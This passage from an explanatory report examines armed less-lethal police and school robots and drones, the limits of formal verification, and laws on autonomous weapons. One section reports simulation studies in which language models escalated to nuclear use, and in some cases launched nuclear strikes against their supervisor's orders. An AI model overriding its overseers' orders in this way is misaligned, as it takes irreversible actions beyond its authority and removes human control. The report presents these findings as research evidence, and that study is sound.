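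The trial and the rollouts also measured different things. The London figures include handcuffing and other restraint. In Chicago, officers who used minor force on someone who was not actively resisting had to report it only if someone was injured or claimed to be, so an increase in such force could go largely unrecorded. The London trial also compared Taser shifts with unarmed ones, so the Taser introduced a visible weapon. Chicago patrol officers already wore guns, and adding a Taser may not have changed much for the people who saw them.

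A trial compares shifts in the same months, so a crime wave affects both groups equally. But a one-year trial can't show how officers behave once the weapon is routine. A rollout study can follow officers for years, but training, equipment and crime all change in that time. In Chicago, the estimated effect changed from an increase to a decrease after two and a half years, so a study that stopped in 2012 would have reported only the increase.

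Few trials have tested this question. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, searched for rigorous American studies of ways to reduce police force and complaints. They found 18, of which ten concerned body cameras and only one tested adding or banning an intermediate weapon such as a Taser. The available evidence suggests that a milder weapon can increase the total use of force but doesn't always do so.

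### When a machine is shot down

Unlike a Taser, a robot keeps its operators away from danger, which could make them more willing to send it but also calmer when something goes wrong. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested the second idea on 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

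None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the other teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and shows of force, and some players joked about the loss. One Army officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three recommendations for strikes all came from the other teams.

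The games alone can't separate the effect of having no crew aboard from the effect of having no deaths. Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 military officers and varied what happened to the pilot. The officers favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived. Two real incidents fit this pattern. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

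For a police robot, the closest parallel is someone smashing it with a bat. Officers might well respond less harshly than if the same person had attacked a colleague, which is an advantage of sending a machine. The games don't show how readily police would use the robot on people in the first place, but Lin-Greenberg argues in an earlier abstract that drones lead states to use force more often, even as they limit escalation during a crisis.

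Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, make an argument about war that resembles the worry about Tasers. Autonomous weapons put fewer of an attacking country's soldiers at risk, so its leaders face less political damage from going to war. Even if each war then kills fewer people, total deaths can rise because there are more wars. The paper predicts this effect but does not test it experimentally.

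### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have let software make the decisions. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five language models played the leaders of invented countries for 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) explains that they chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to war. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. It also describes later simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's orders.

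*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* also describes a later test with a wider range of foreign-policy decisions. In that test, Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another as the leaders of two nuclear superpowers. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games, Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, however badly it was losing.

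The rules strongly influenced these results. GPT-5.2 reached that level in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Eight models picked one of five responses to each of many variations of 76 crisis scenarios. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use in less than 2 percent.

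The gap between 2 percent and 86 percent is partly due to the length of Payne's games. They lasted about 16 turns on average, and a single use of nuclear weapons was enough for a game to count. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. An opponent that keeps escalating could account for much of the rest.

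Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The language of the prompt can also affect the answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the last move of a game in which a nuclear launch guaranteed victory without retaliation, and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

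These experiments differ greatly from a robot facing one person, so the percentages above are not a sound basis for estimating how often a robot would spray people. A model playing a president reads a written briefing and picks from a menu that includes nuclear weapons, while a robot in a stairwell has a second or two to respond to camera images of someone who may be drunk, frightened or deaf. The robot's designers may not use a language model, and if they do, they can prevent it from controlling the weapon.

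The inconsistency is more relevant, because it could also affect a model used for a different task. If a small change in wording or a second run can change a language model's answer from "wait" to "attack", the model is a poor choice for deciding when a robot may fire. A verified monitor would still cap each dose, but it would not prevent the robot from spraying someone when waiting would have worked.

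### The number of uses is outside the proof

The theorem about the irritant dispenser holds for any number of encounters, but expected deaths equal the number of uses multiplied by the risk of death per use.

Suppose a police force uses a less-lethal weapon 1,000 times a year, then replaces it with a robot that is half as dangerous per use. Because the robot is safer and easier to send, the police use it five times as often.

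| | Uses a year | Risk of death per use | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old weapon | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Robot | 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 |

Expected deaths are 2.5 times as high, even though the risk per use has halved and the robot has obeyed its limit every time. At that lower risk, expected deaths rise if the force more than doubles its uses.

The same figures can arise even if the robot is no safer than the old weapon. Suppose the original 1,000 encounters still carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, and the 4,000 new ones involve calmer, healthier people whose risk is about 1 in 2,700. The new encounters add 1.5 deaths, for a total of 2.5, and the average risk is again 1 in 2,000. A manufacturer could still truthfully advertise that the risk per use had halved.

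This calculation leaves out the people police would otherwise have shot. If half of police shootings are fatal, the robot would offset its 1.5 extra deaths by replacing three shootings a year. Whether it increases or reduces deaths overall could therefore depend on fewer than one in 1,000 of its uses, a difference that would be hard to detect in a study like the one in Chicago.

Engineers can include the number of uses in the proof. A shared counter could lock every robot in the force after 1,000 uses in a year. If the risk of death is 1 in 2,000 per use, that would keep expected deaths from the robots at or below 0.5 a year. The counter is as easy to verify as the cap on irritant, but the 1,001st request might come when the only alternative is a gun. The force would therefore want a way to override the lock, and someone would have to decide who may override it.

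## Armed robots and drones in police, military and school use

The robots and drones that police, armies and schools have armed give some evidence of how a machine's purpose changes after purchase. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023), a legal study, sorts police robots by how much they can do without a human and by what police use them for, including force. Autonomy and use need separate assessment because many police drones now fly themselves, but a person still decides whether to use force in every less-lethal system described below.

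### North Dakota and Dallas

In 2015 North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones. The bill's sponsor had wanted to ban all weapons on them, but the legislature narrowed the ban after lobbying by a police association. State law therefore allowed police to fly drones armed with Tasers, pepper spray or rubber bullets. The law made the word "lethal" the legal boundary, although weapons it permitted sometimes kill. It shows none of the three routes of escalation, and there was nothing for a proof to cover, because it concerned no particular machine.

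In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out inside a college building. Police fixed explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and detonated them. The police chief said other options would have exposed officers to grave danger. The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school, reports that US police have not used a robot for lethal force since.

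The Dallas case involved both later modification and widening use, because police added explosives to a robot bought for bomb disposal and used it to kill a man. Even if engineers had proved beforehand that the robot always stopped before touching anyone, the theorem could have remained true, since the robot killed the man without touching him. Signed code would not have stopped the police either, because they did not need to change any software.

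### Axon's Taser drone

In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced a drone that would carry a Taser. The company wanted the remotely operated drone to be able to incapacitate a shooter in under 60 seconds, with a working prototype in 2023 and a finished product in 2024. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that, at the time, the only viable response to a mass shooter was another person with a gun. He thought equipping a building with such drones could cost about as much as its fire-suppression system, or less.

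Axon promised several safeguards. Formal verification could have backed up part of each one:

| Axon's safeguard | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| An authenticated human operator makes every decision to use force | The Taser never fires without a command from an authorised account | Whether the operator has picked the right person |
| Operators use minimal, non-deadly force | The number and length of shocks stay below a cap | Whether any force was necessary, and whether the person survives |
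| A committee reviews recordings of every use | The Taser cannot fire unless the recorder is running | What the committee does about a bad decision |

Axon's ethics board had already considered police use of such drones, and most of its members had voted against going ahead. Axon then announced the drone as a response to mass shootings, for use in places including schools. According to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's former chair, Barry Friedman, had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board. Within a week of the announcement, nine of the twelve members resigned, writing that they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner. Axon paused the project, and Techdirt's *Company That Turned ‘Excited Delirium’ Into A Thing* (2022) credits the resignations. The following year, The Markup reports, Axon bought a maker of military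 drones.

The intended use widened unusually early in this case, between the ethics review and the announcement, before anyone had built the drone. A proof written for the police version would have carried over to schools without a change to the code. But its world model would have been wrong, because it would have described adults in the street rather than children in crowded school corridors.

### San Francisco's two votes

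In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with robots when lives were at imminent risk and the danger outweighed any other option. The police had in mind remotely controlled robots carrying explosives, as in Dallas. Before the vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had warned of "mission creep", or widening use, citing examples such as military Predator drones flying over protests. After a public outcry, the board reversed itself a week later and barred police from using robots to kill.

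The first vote was an attempt to widen the robots' use, which ended before any robot carried an explosive charge. The votes would not have affected the validity of any proof about how the robots drove. EFF considers San Francisco the first city with such a ban but thinks other cities should go further, with rules that cover drones as well as ground robots and also forbid pepper spray, Tasers, rubber bullets and deliberate collisions.

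Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* describes a voluntary pledge by six robot companies not to weaponise their robots or the software that runs them. The terms of sale of Boston Dynamics, which makes the best-known robot dog, also forbid customers to use its robots as weapons or to harm or intimidate anyone. According to an ACLU of Florida article, the company threatens to revoke the licence of a customer who arms one. But the same article mentions that a rival, Ghost Robotics, had built a robot dog carrying a rifle for the military market. The pledge binds only the companies that sign it, so a buyer who wants an armed robot can go to another company.

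### Turrets and tear gas

Armies and police outside the United States have used remotely operated less-lethal weapons on crowds. In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a turret above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. It can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps lock onto and track a target, but a soldier decides whether to fire, so in the Pentagon's terms the turret is at most semi-autonomous. The army said it would not use live ammunition.

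As installed, the turret isn't an example of any of the three routes, because it was meant for crowd control from the start. However, its manufacturer, Smart Shooter, sells similar aiming technology for ordinary rifles, so most of the engineering is the same for sponge and metal ammunition. A proof that the turret fires only when locked onto the soldier's chosen target would apply to both, and would make the lethal version more accurate.

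Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border in 2018. Police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching towards Delhi in February 2024. Some farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' rotors, a tactic few engineers would have included in a world model.

Repeated application of tear gas can affect a whole crowd. A verified cap on each drone's canisters would not limit how much gas a person breathes when several drones and ground launchers fire into the same street.

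### Pepper gel in American schools

The idea that Axon had paused reached schools in 2026 through a smaller company, Mithril Defense of Austin, Texas, and its Campus Guardian Angel system. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported in July that schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia would be the first to have it. Its sequence is as follows:

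1. A teacher presses a panic button, and drones leave charging boxes inside the school.
2. Pilots in Austin fly them towards the attacker at up to 50 mph, using the school's cameras and a 3-D map of the building.
3. The pilots try to distract the attacker with sirens and strobe lights, or spray pepper gel.
4. They can ram the attacker at up to 60 mph.

Jacobs, in *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack*, gives the top speed in corridors as 100 mph. Accounts also differ on when the pilots would ram someone. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter* puts ramming after the other measures have failed. But the company's director of tactical operations told Geo News (*Drones to fight school shooters*, 2026) that pilots go straight to ramming or gel if someone is already shooting. A 1-kilogram drone at 60 mph carries about 360 joules of kinetic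 energy.

The system is remotely controlled, and the company stresses that artificial intelligence does not operate the drones. The pilots will ask local police for permission to use force, but in an emergency they won't wait for an answer. The decision may therefore rest with a private employee about 1,000 miles from the school, watching video from a drone flying at 22 metres per second. If the video arrived a quarter of a second late, the drone would already be 5 or 6 metres further on.

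By October the system was in use at fewer schools than the summer's headlines had suggested. Deltona High School in Florida had begun using it, but officials told reporters that it was not yet operational in at least five of the participating schools. A spokesperson for the school district in Broward County, where one of the Florida pilot programmes is based, said that the district had not evaluated or authorised any specific capability, including pepper spray. Nobody has used the drones in a real shooting. The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, concedes that they cannot get through doors or some kinds of window and that a gunman could shoot them down. A closed door might also have stopped a drone at Uvalde, where police waited more than an hour before entering the classroom.

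So far, the only early signs of widening use are the company's own statements. Its leaders told the Wall Street Journal, according to Jacobs, that the drones would fly only against active shooters. But in The Spokesman-Review's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, Marston said that the drones would not break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife. The company is also developing versions for workplaces and places of worship. It has no plans for lethal weapons. A proof that the gel never fires without a pilot's command would still hold if the drones were used against someone with a knife or in a church.

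The drones launch in groups of three, so limiting repeated application would require a shared record of doses like the one described earlier for irritant robots.

The pilot at nine schools is unlikely to show whether the drones stop shooters. The Spokesman-Review cites a Washington Post count of 435 school shootings since 1999, or about 16 a year, and the United States has roughly 130,000 schools. At that rate, nine average schools would have one shooting about every 900 years. Geo News cites a broader count of 233 incidents involving firearms in 2025, or one about every 60 years for nine schools. High schools face a higher risk than primary schools, so the true interval is probably shorter, but still far longer than any pilot programme.

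If each school had one false alarm a year, false alarms would outnumber real incidents by more than 500 to one, even on the broader count. Outside drills, pilots would gain almost all their experience from situations the drones were not bought for. At the price Jacobs reports, about $8 per student per month, a school of Deltona's size would pay about $160,000 a year. A school that pays this much for drones it never uses may look for other uses, and an obvious first one is stopping someone with a knife.

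### Skydio's pledge

Skydio supplies drones to many American police departments. In 2020 it published principles that included the sentence "We will not put weapons on our drones". On 15 June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on the podcast Decoder that the company had got some things wrong, such as leading people to believe that it would stop the military from arming its drones. He said he no longer thought it was Skydio's place to do so.

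DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) describes US Army soldiers in Germany in 2025 dropping live grenades from a Skydio drone with a 3D-printed release mechanism. A human operator released the grenades. Some people at Skydio had wanted the company to stop such experiments, but they lost the argument. Skydio's no-weapons pledge was still on its website in June 2026.

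Bry argues that bans stop the wrong customers, since responsible buyers obey a company's terms of service and terrorists ignore them. DroneXL accepts that this problem is real but finds the argument self-serving, because it would also justify removing every limit on what a defence contractor may build. The argument is also weak when applied to police, who obey contracts, so a ban in the terms of service would probably stop them.

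The grenade tests are a clear case of later modification and of a new purpose, since the drone normally carries a camera. A proof about its flight would have assumed a certain weight, so it would not cover the sudden loss of weight when the drone drops its load.

Bry was answering a question about soldiers and did not propose arming police drones. EFF worries that whether police arm drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on laws. In November, Axon agreed to invest $1.2 billion in Skydio and become the only distributor of its drones to public-safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). Axon, which once planned a Taser small enough for a drone, will therefore sell one of the most widely used police drones. That would make an armed version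 easier to produce, but it isn't evidence that either company intends to make one.

### A magnet in Sacramento and a draft in New Orleans

On 18 June 2026 deputies in Sacramento County, California, surrounded a house where a man wanted for breaching parole was hiding. CBS News' *Sacramento County deputies use drone to disarm suspect in standoff* reports that someone had seen him earlier with a firearm. A drone found him in a corner of the garage, holding a knife and not responding. The deputies thought he might be playing dead or lying in wait. They taped a strong magnet to a drone, and the pilot flew it within inches of his hand and pulled the knife away.

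NBC Palm Springs' *Drone Uses Magnet to Disarm Standoff Suspect* (2026) adds that the deputies then realised he had an altered level of consciousness and was not setting an ambush. They sent in a police dog, which bit him. He was treated for a minor wound from the bite, the only injury in either account.

As in Dallas, police improvised this modification on the spot, but this one lowered the risk to everyone. It could still have undermined a proof about the drone's flight, because the magnet added weight and a strong magnet can disturb the compass that many drones use to hold their heading. Locking the drone to its approved weight to rule out dangerous payloads would have ruled out the magnet too.

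In June, the New Orleans police website carried a drone manual that allowed weapons on drones if the police superintendent approved in writing, according to *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* (Gault, 2026). The version adopted on 1 July bans weapons and hazardous materials of any kind. The department called the earlier text a draft and said it would not arm its drones. In August, the city council voted unanimously to require quarterly public reports on police drone use, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026).

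The episode shows how small a change can widen use. The difference between a ban and permission at a single official's discretion was one sentence in a manual, and every theorem about the drones would have been true under either version. The episode is not an example of any of the three routes, because no drone changed and nobody used force.

### Flying alone, firing on command

Police drones are quickly becoming autonomous in flight. Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones* reports that by February 2026 more than 1,000 police and other public-safety agencies had federal waivers to fly surveillance drones that largely navigate themselves. Staffing is driving the change. According to Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026), Bry told a conference in August that a city with 168 drones and one pilot for each would need "a gymnasium full of people". He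 expects operators to manage missions rather than fly the drones themselves.

There is no well-documented case of a police force, army or school deploying a less-lethal robot that selects a person and uses force without a human decision. Lethal weapons have been given more autonomy. Guns that defend warships can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and a UN panel reported in 2021 that attack drones in Libya had been programmed to strike without a link to an operator, although it did not establish that they had killed anyone that way.

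Verification is useful even for weapons that don't fire autonomously. The proof for the toy spray controller allowed requests to arrive in any pattern, so it holds whether they come from software or from a pilot in Austin. Makers could put such monitors on remotely controlled weapons today. However, a proof can't keep the human decision meaningful. If one operator had to supervise ten armed drones, the system could satisfy a rule that a person must approve each shot even if the operator spent only two seconds on each.

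### Supporters, critics and a moratorium

Supporters argue that drones can respond when nobody else can arrive in time. Marston says that most of the shooting in an attack happens in the first 120 seconds, and his company aims to reach an attacker within 15. Matt Dubnik, a Georgia legislator who backed the school drones, points to campuses that have no police officer. Axon claims, in Roebuck (2026), *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*, that agencies using Skydio's unarmed drone system have cut response times to priority calls by as much as 65 percent.

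The other advantage is distance, because an officer who isn't in danger has less reason to shoot. Mithril's chief pilot says that his team can take every corner first because a drone is only metal and plastic. Sacramento is the best example, since deputies might have killed the man if they had gone into that garage on foot and he had moved his hand.

Critics reply that people use force more often when it is easier to use. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Jacobs repeats, that force will be overused if people can apply it remotely and without risk. The City of London trial gives this some support, since force rose on shifts with a Taser even though officers hardly ever fired it. But those officers dealt with people face to face, and nobody has run such a trial with robots. EFF also objects that a gunman who shoots at a drone may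 hit people fleeing behind it. Marston accepts that the drones could injure bystanders.

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on all robotic force by police, including less-lethal force. Police could not equip a robot with a weapon for use against people, use any payload in a way reasonably likely to injure someone, or physically threaten anyone with a robot. The Policing Project argues that American police are poorly overseen and often shielded from liability, which makes the risk unreasonable for now, and that researchers know too little about how such robots affect people. The ban could last until a task force had surveyed the products on the market, set criteria for safety and accountability, and decided which safeguards should come first.

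The Policing Project argues that supporters should want this too, because one disaster with an unregulated armed robot could turn the public against harmless robots used for search and rescue. That is a good argument, and the second reason fits the evidence in earlier sections, where the missing facts were mostly medical and behavioural. A moratorium also has an advantage over a proof because it restricts the owner.

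The proposal has drawbacks and gaps. Its ban on payloads likely to cause injury might have stopped the Sacramento deputies, since pulling a knife out of someone's hand can cut them. It is also written for policing agencies, and the pilots in Austin work for Mithril, a private company. Taken literally, it would stop a sheriff's deputy from flying a pepper-gel drone in a Florida school but let Mithril's pilots do so.

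In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) wrote on 30 November that many Americans are realising no laws protect them from armed police drones and robots. This is slightly too sweeping, given North Dakota's law and San Francisco's ban, but both cover only lethal force, so neither would prohibit a police drone with a Taser.

### How often purposes widen

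These cases show that police can convert a robot into a weapon within hours and that a company can abandon a pledge. They do not show how often armed systems stay within their original purpose, because nobody has counted the systems that did. For example, if journalists reported conversions by five police forces, that would be every force with an armed robot if only five had one, but 1 percent of them if 500 did.

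News coverage can bias the picture in both directions. A robot that sits unused for ten years gets no coverage, which makes widening use look more common than it is. But the most likely kind of widening, a few more uses each year on slightly less dangerous people, also gets no coverage, which makes widening look less common.

Dallas is the only case where the number of agencies able to do the same is even roughly known. Hundreds of American bomb squads have robots that could carry explosives to a person, and in the ten years since, none has repeated what Dallas did. That is real evidence against the idea that one lethal use soon makes the next one routine. It is weaker evidence about pepper gel, which police and schools would find much easier to justify. *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home* (Bindman) gives a much larger figure of about 1,500 US police agencies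 with drone programmes, but this can't serve as a similar count for armed drones because it covers drones that carry cameras.

Measuring the rate would require a register of every armed robot, listing the purpose its owner gave when buying it and each use. The task force that the Policing Project suggests could start the register with its survey of products. The school drones would be easy to register now, while there are only nine schools to follow and the owners have just written down what the drones are for.

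## What laws and directives require of a non-lethal autonomous system

Governments are still writing the rules for weapons that choose their own targets. The main rules and drafts cover how such a weapon behaves, who controls it, or whether anyone may use it, but none lets a maker certify it as non-lethal. The closest thing to a certifiable limit is the US aviation rule described earlier, which caps the injury a small drone may cause by hitting someone, but that rule was written for accidents.

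### The word "lethal" in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts met in Geneva to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group worked by consensus, so a single country could block any sentence in the draft.

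The group's mandate contained the word "lethal", which is awkward because whether a weapon kills depends partly on how someone uses it. If "lethal" described the outcome, a missile would be exempt when it hit an unstaffed radar station and covered when it killed someone. If it described the maker's intention, a government could exempt a weapon by relabelling it. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a revised definition at the September 2025 session.

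The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) defines lethal autonomous weapons systems as combinations of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Such a system still meets the definition even if it "can be used in a way that does not result in loss of life", for example to damage objects or cause injury.

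The main definition doesn't mention death, so read literally it covers an autonomous pepper-spray robot. The added clause covers systems that can be used without killing, but leaves open how to treat a system that can only be used that way. A maker could argue that such a robot was never a "lethal" system, but would have to show that it cannot kill. Given the injury data, the maker could not show this for a robot that uses electric shocks or blunt projectiles.

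Hours before the group adopted its final report on the night of 4 September 2026, in den Bosch put on record the group's understanding of the definition, by then paragraph 25. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. The system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on those tests and had not adopted them.

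The Pentagon's definition of a non-lethal weapon relies on much the same two tests. The Geneva group's 2026 wording refers to an engagement that results in loss of life, and on the chair's reading it would cover any system capable of such an engagement, even one that rarely kills anyone. A Taser robot could therefore meet the Pentagon's definition of a non-lethal weapon and still be a lethal autonomous weapon under the group's definition. This may change, because the group's definition leaves room for future understandings. The December draft expressly allowed certain types of system to be excluded, and a country that wanted less-lethal robots could ask for such an exclusion.

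In den Bosch also explained when targets count as chosen by people. If soldiers point out a particular group of men at a gate, they have chosen the targets. If they tell the robot to spray anyone who climbs the fence, the robot decides who fits the description, and it still meets the definition.

### The provisions closest to a guarantee

Several provisions of the December draft read a little like specifications. The firmest prohibits the use of a system whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances. Proofs can help with limiting the effects, since a verified cap limits the dose and a verified geofence limits the area, but anticipating the effects requires medical data. The provision does not guarantee non-lethality, because an attack that kills exactly the soldiers it was meant to kill can satisfy it.

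The draft also says that states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Software can enforce the last three with a timer, a geofence and a counter, which engineers already know how to verify. Restricting the type of target depends on perception, which is much harder to verify.

Another measure is to prevent a system from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. An engineer could write this as an invariant: *after launch, the stored dose cap, boundary and end time equal the values the operator authorised*. If only a small verified component can write to the memory holding these values, seL4's isolation proofs supply most of the argument.

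The invariant would not prevent drift in the robot's camera software, which could keep learning and gradually classify more people as attackers. The robot would then spray more people, although every stored parameter was unchanged. The measure also restricts only the machine, so an operator could still raise the cap from 4 grams to 40. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the report's adoption that it understands the paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised. A robot permitted to protect itself might spray someone for throwing a coat over its camera.

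Under the December draft, states are to review later modifications that significantly affect how a system selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. Including effects is valuable because it would cover a switch to a stronger irritant in the same tank. However, each state would be reviewing its own weapon, and a series of small changes might escape review because nobody considered any one of them significant.

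The draft also calls for testing, including realistic simulations. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, objected that simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. This is a fair criticism of testing a neural network that has to recognise people, but a weaker one of testing a dose monitor, which is simple enough that engineers can prove its behaviour and use the tests to check the valve.

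The adopted report is weaker than the drafts. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and other states insisted on removing references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that the July draft had required systems to have these four qualities. The cuts are especially damaging to verification because predictability is the requirement a proof addresses most directly, and engineers do most of their proving during design and development.

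### Two more years of talks

The treaty's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. After five days they gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on such rules, including a majority of the treaty's members, but the members could act only by consensus.

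For now, the Geneva provisions create no new duty for a maker of less-lethal robots, but a future agreement could go much further than the drafts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of people. As worded, that would cover a robot that sprays pepper gel as well as one that fires bullets, with no exception for low risk. The ICRC argues partly from experience with other weapons, which people have acquired, modified and misused in ways that made violations worse, and a proof about the original machine does not rule this out.

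### How the Pentagon treats people and equipment

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers non-lethal as well as lethal force. Under the 2023 text, senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment are exempt from this review. The exemption can cover an autonomous jammer that disables a vehicle's radio, but not an autonomous robot that sprays or shocks a person, even at a mild dose.

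The distinction between force against equipment and force against people is sensible, since force meant to be non-lethal can still kill a person with a heart condition. It is less reliable when disabling equipment can make something fall. A jammer that brings down a drone over a crowd has applied force only to equipment, but the drone may still land on someone.

A weapon aimed at people can avoid the special review if it counts as semi-autonomous, meaning that an operator has selected the individual or specific group it engages. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the directive does not say how tightly defined a group must be. In its example, a drone swarm is sent to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.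 The same problem arises with crowds, which scatter faster than tanks. If an operator selected ten men outside an embassy and they ran into side streets, the robot would have to identify which people were among the ten.

The same weapon can also move between categories. According to Just Security, the defence company Anduril makes drones that can carry out a whole attack alone, but in 2023 its chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target. A proof that a weapon never engages without an operator's command could keep it in the semi-autonomous category. The proof would have to cover every mode in the software, including any that users have switched off.

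The directive also requires verification of hardware and software, realistic testing, and designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A formal proof would count towards verification but could not replace testing. The phrase about human judgment has no formal definition. In 2016 American diplomats told the UN that it was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the circumstances. That is reasonable policy, but an engineer can't prove that software meets a requirement whose meaning changes from one mission to the next.

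The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. The White House ordered an update in June, due in early September, but the 2023 text of the policy is still the latest version to have been widely reported.

### Why police robots fall under different law

The CCW governs armed conflict, so an agreement under it would not cover a police force that sent a robot to an ordinary arrest. Human rights law applies instead, and it is stricter about when force is allowed. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat, but police may use force only when it is absolutely necessary, as a last resort and in proportion to the danger. Police must also take precautions and be accountable for their actions. The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would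 probably be incompatible with these requirements.

Unlike most weapons, irritants are restricted more tightly in war than in policing. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids tear gas and pepper spray as a method of warfare but lets police use them against their own citizens. The irritant robot could therefore be legal for police but illegal in war, even with the same 4-gram cap.

The UN human rights office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020) defines these weapons as ones that carry a lower risk of death or serious injury than firearms in expected or reasonably foreseeable use. Like the Pentagon's 1996 policy, this sets a relative standard, with no limit on the number of deaths. The guidance also warns against repeated or prolonged exposure to irritants and electric shocks. A verified cap on the total dose would help police follow that advice, and is probably the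 best legal use for the proofs in this field.

Force must also be necessary. Suppose a drunk man holding a bottle would put it down if the robot waited another ten seconds, but the robot sprays him. Even if it sprays him only once, well within its cap, and he recovers within the hour, the spraying was unlawful if waiting was a safe alternative. A model checker could prove that the robot never sprays anyone unless its software has classified talking as unsuccessful, but it could not prove that ten seconds of recorded warnings gave a frightened or deaf man a fair chance to comply.

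### Bills that would ban the weapon

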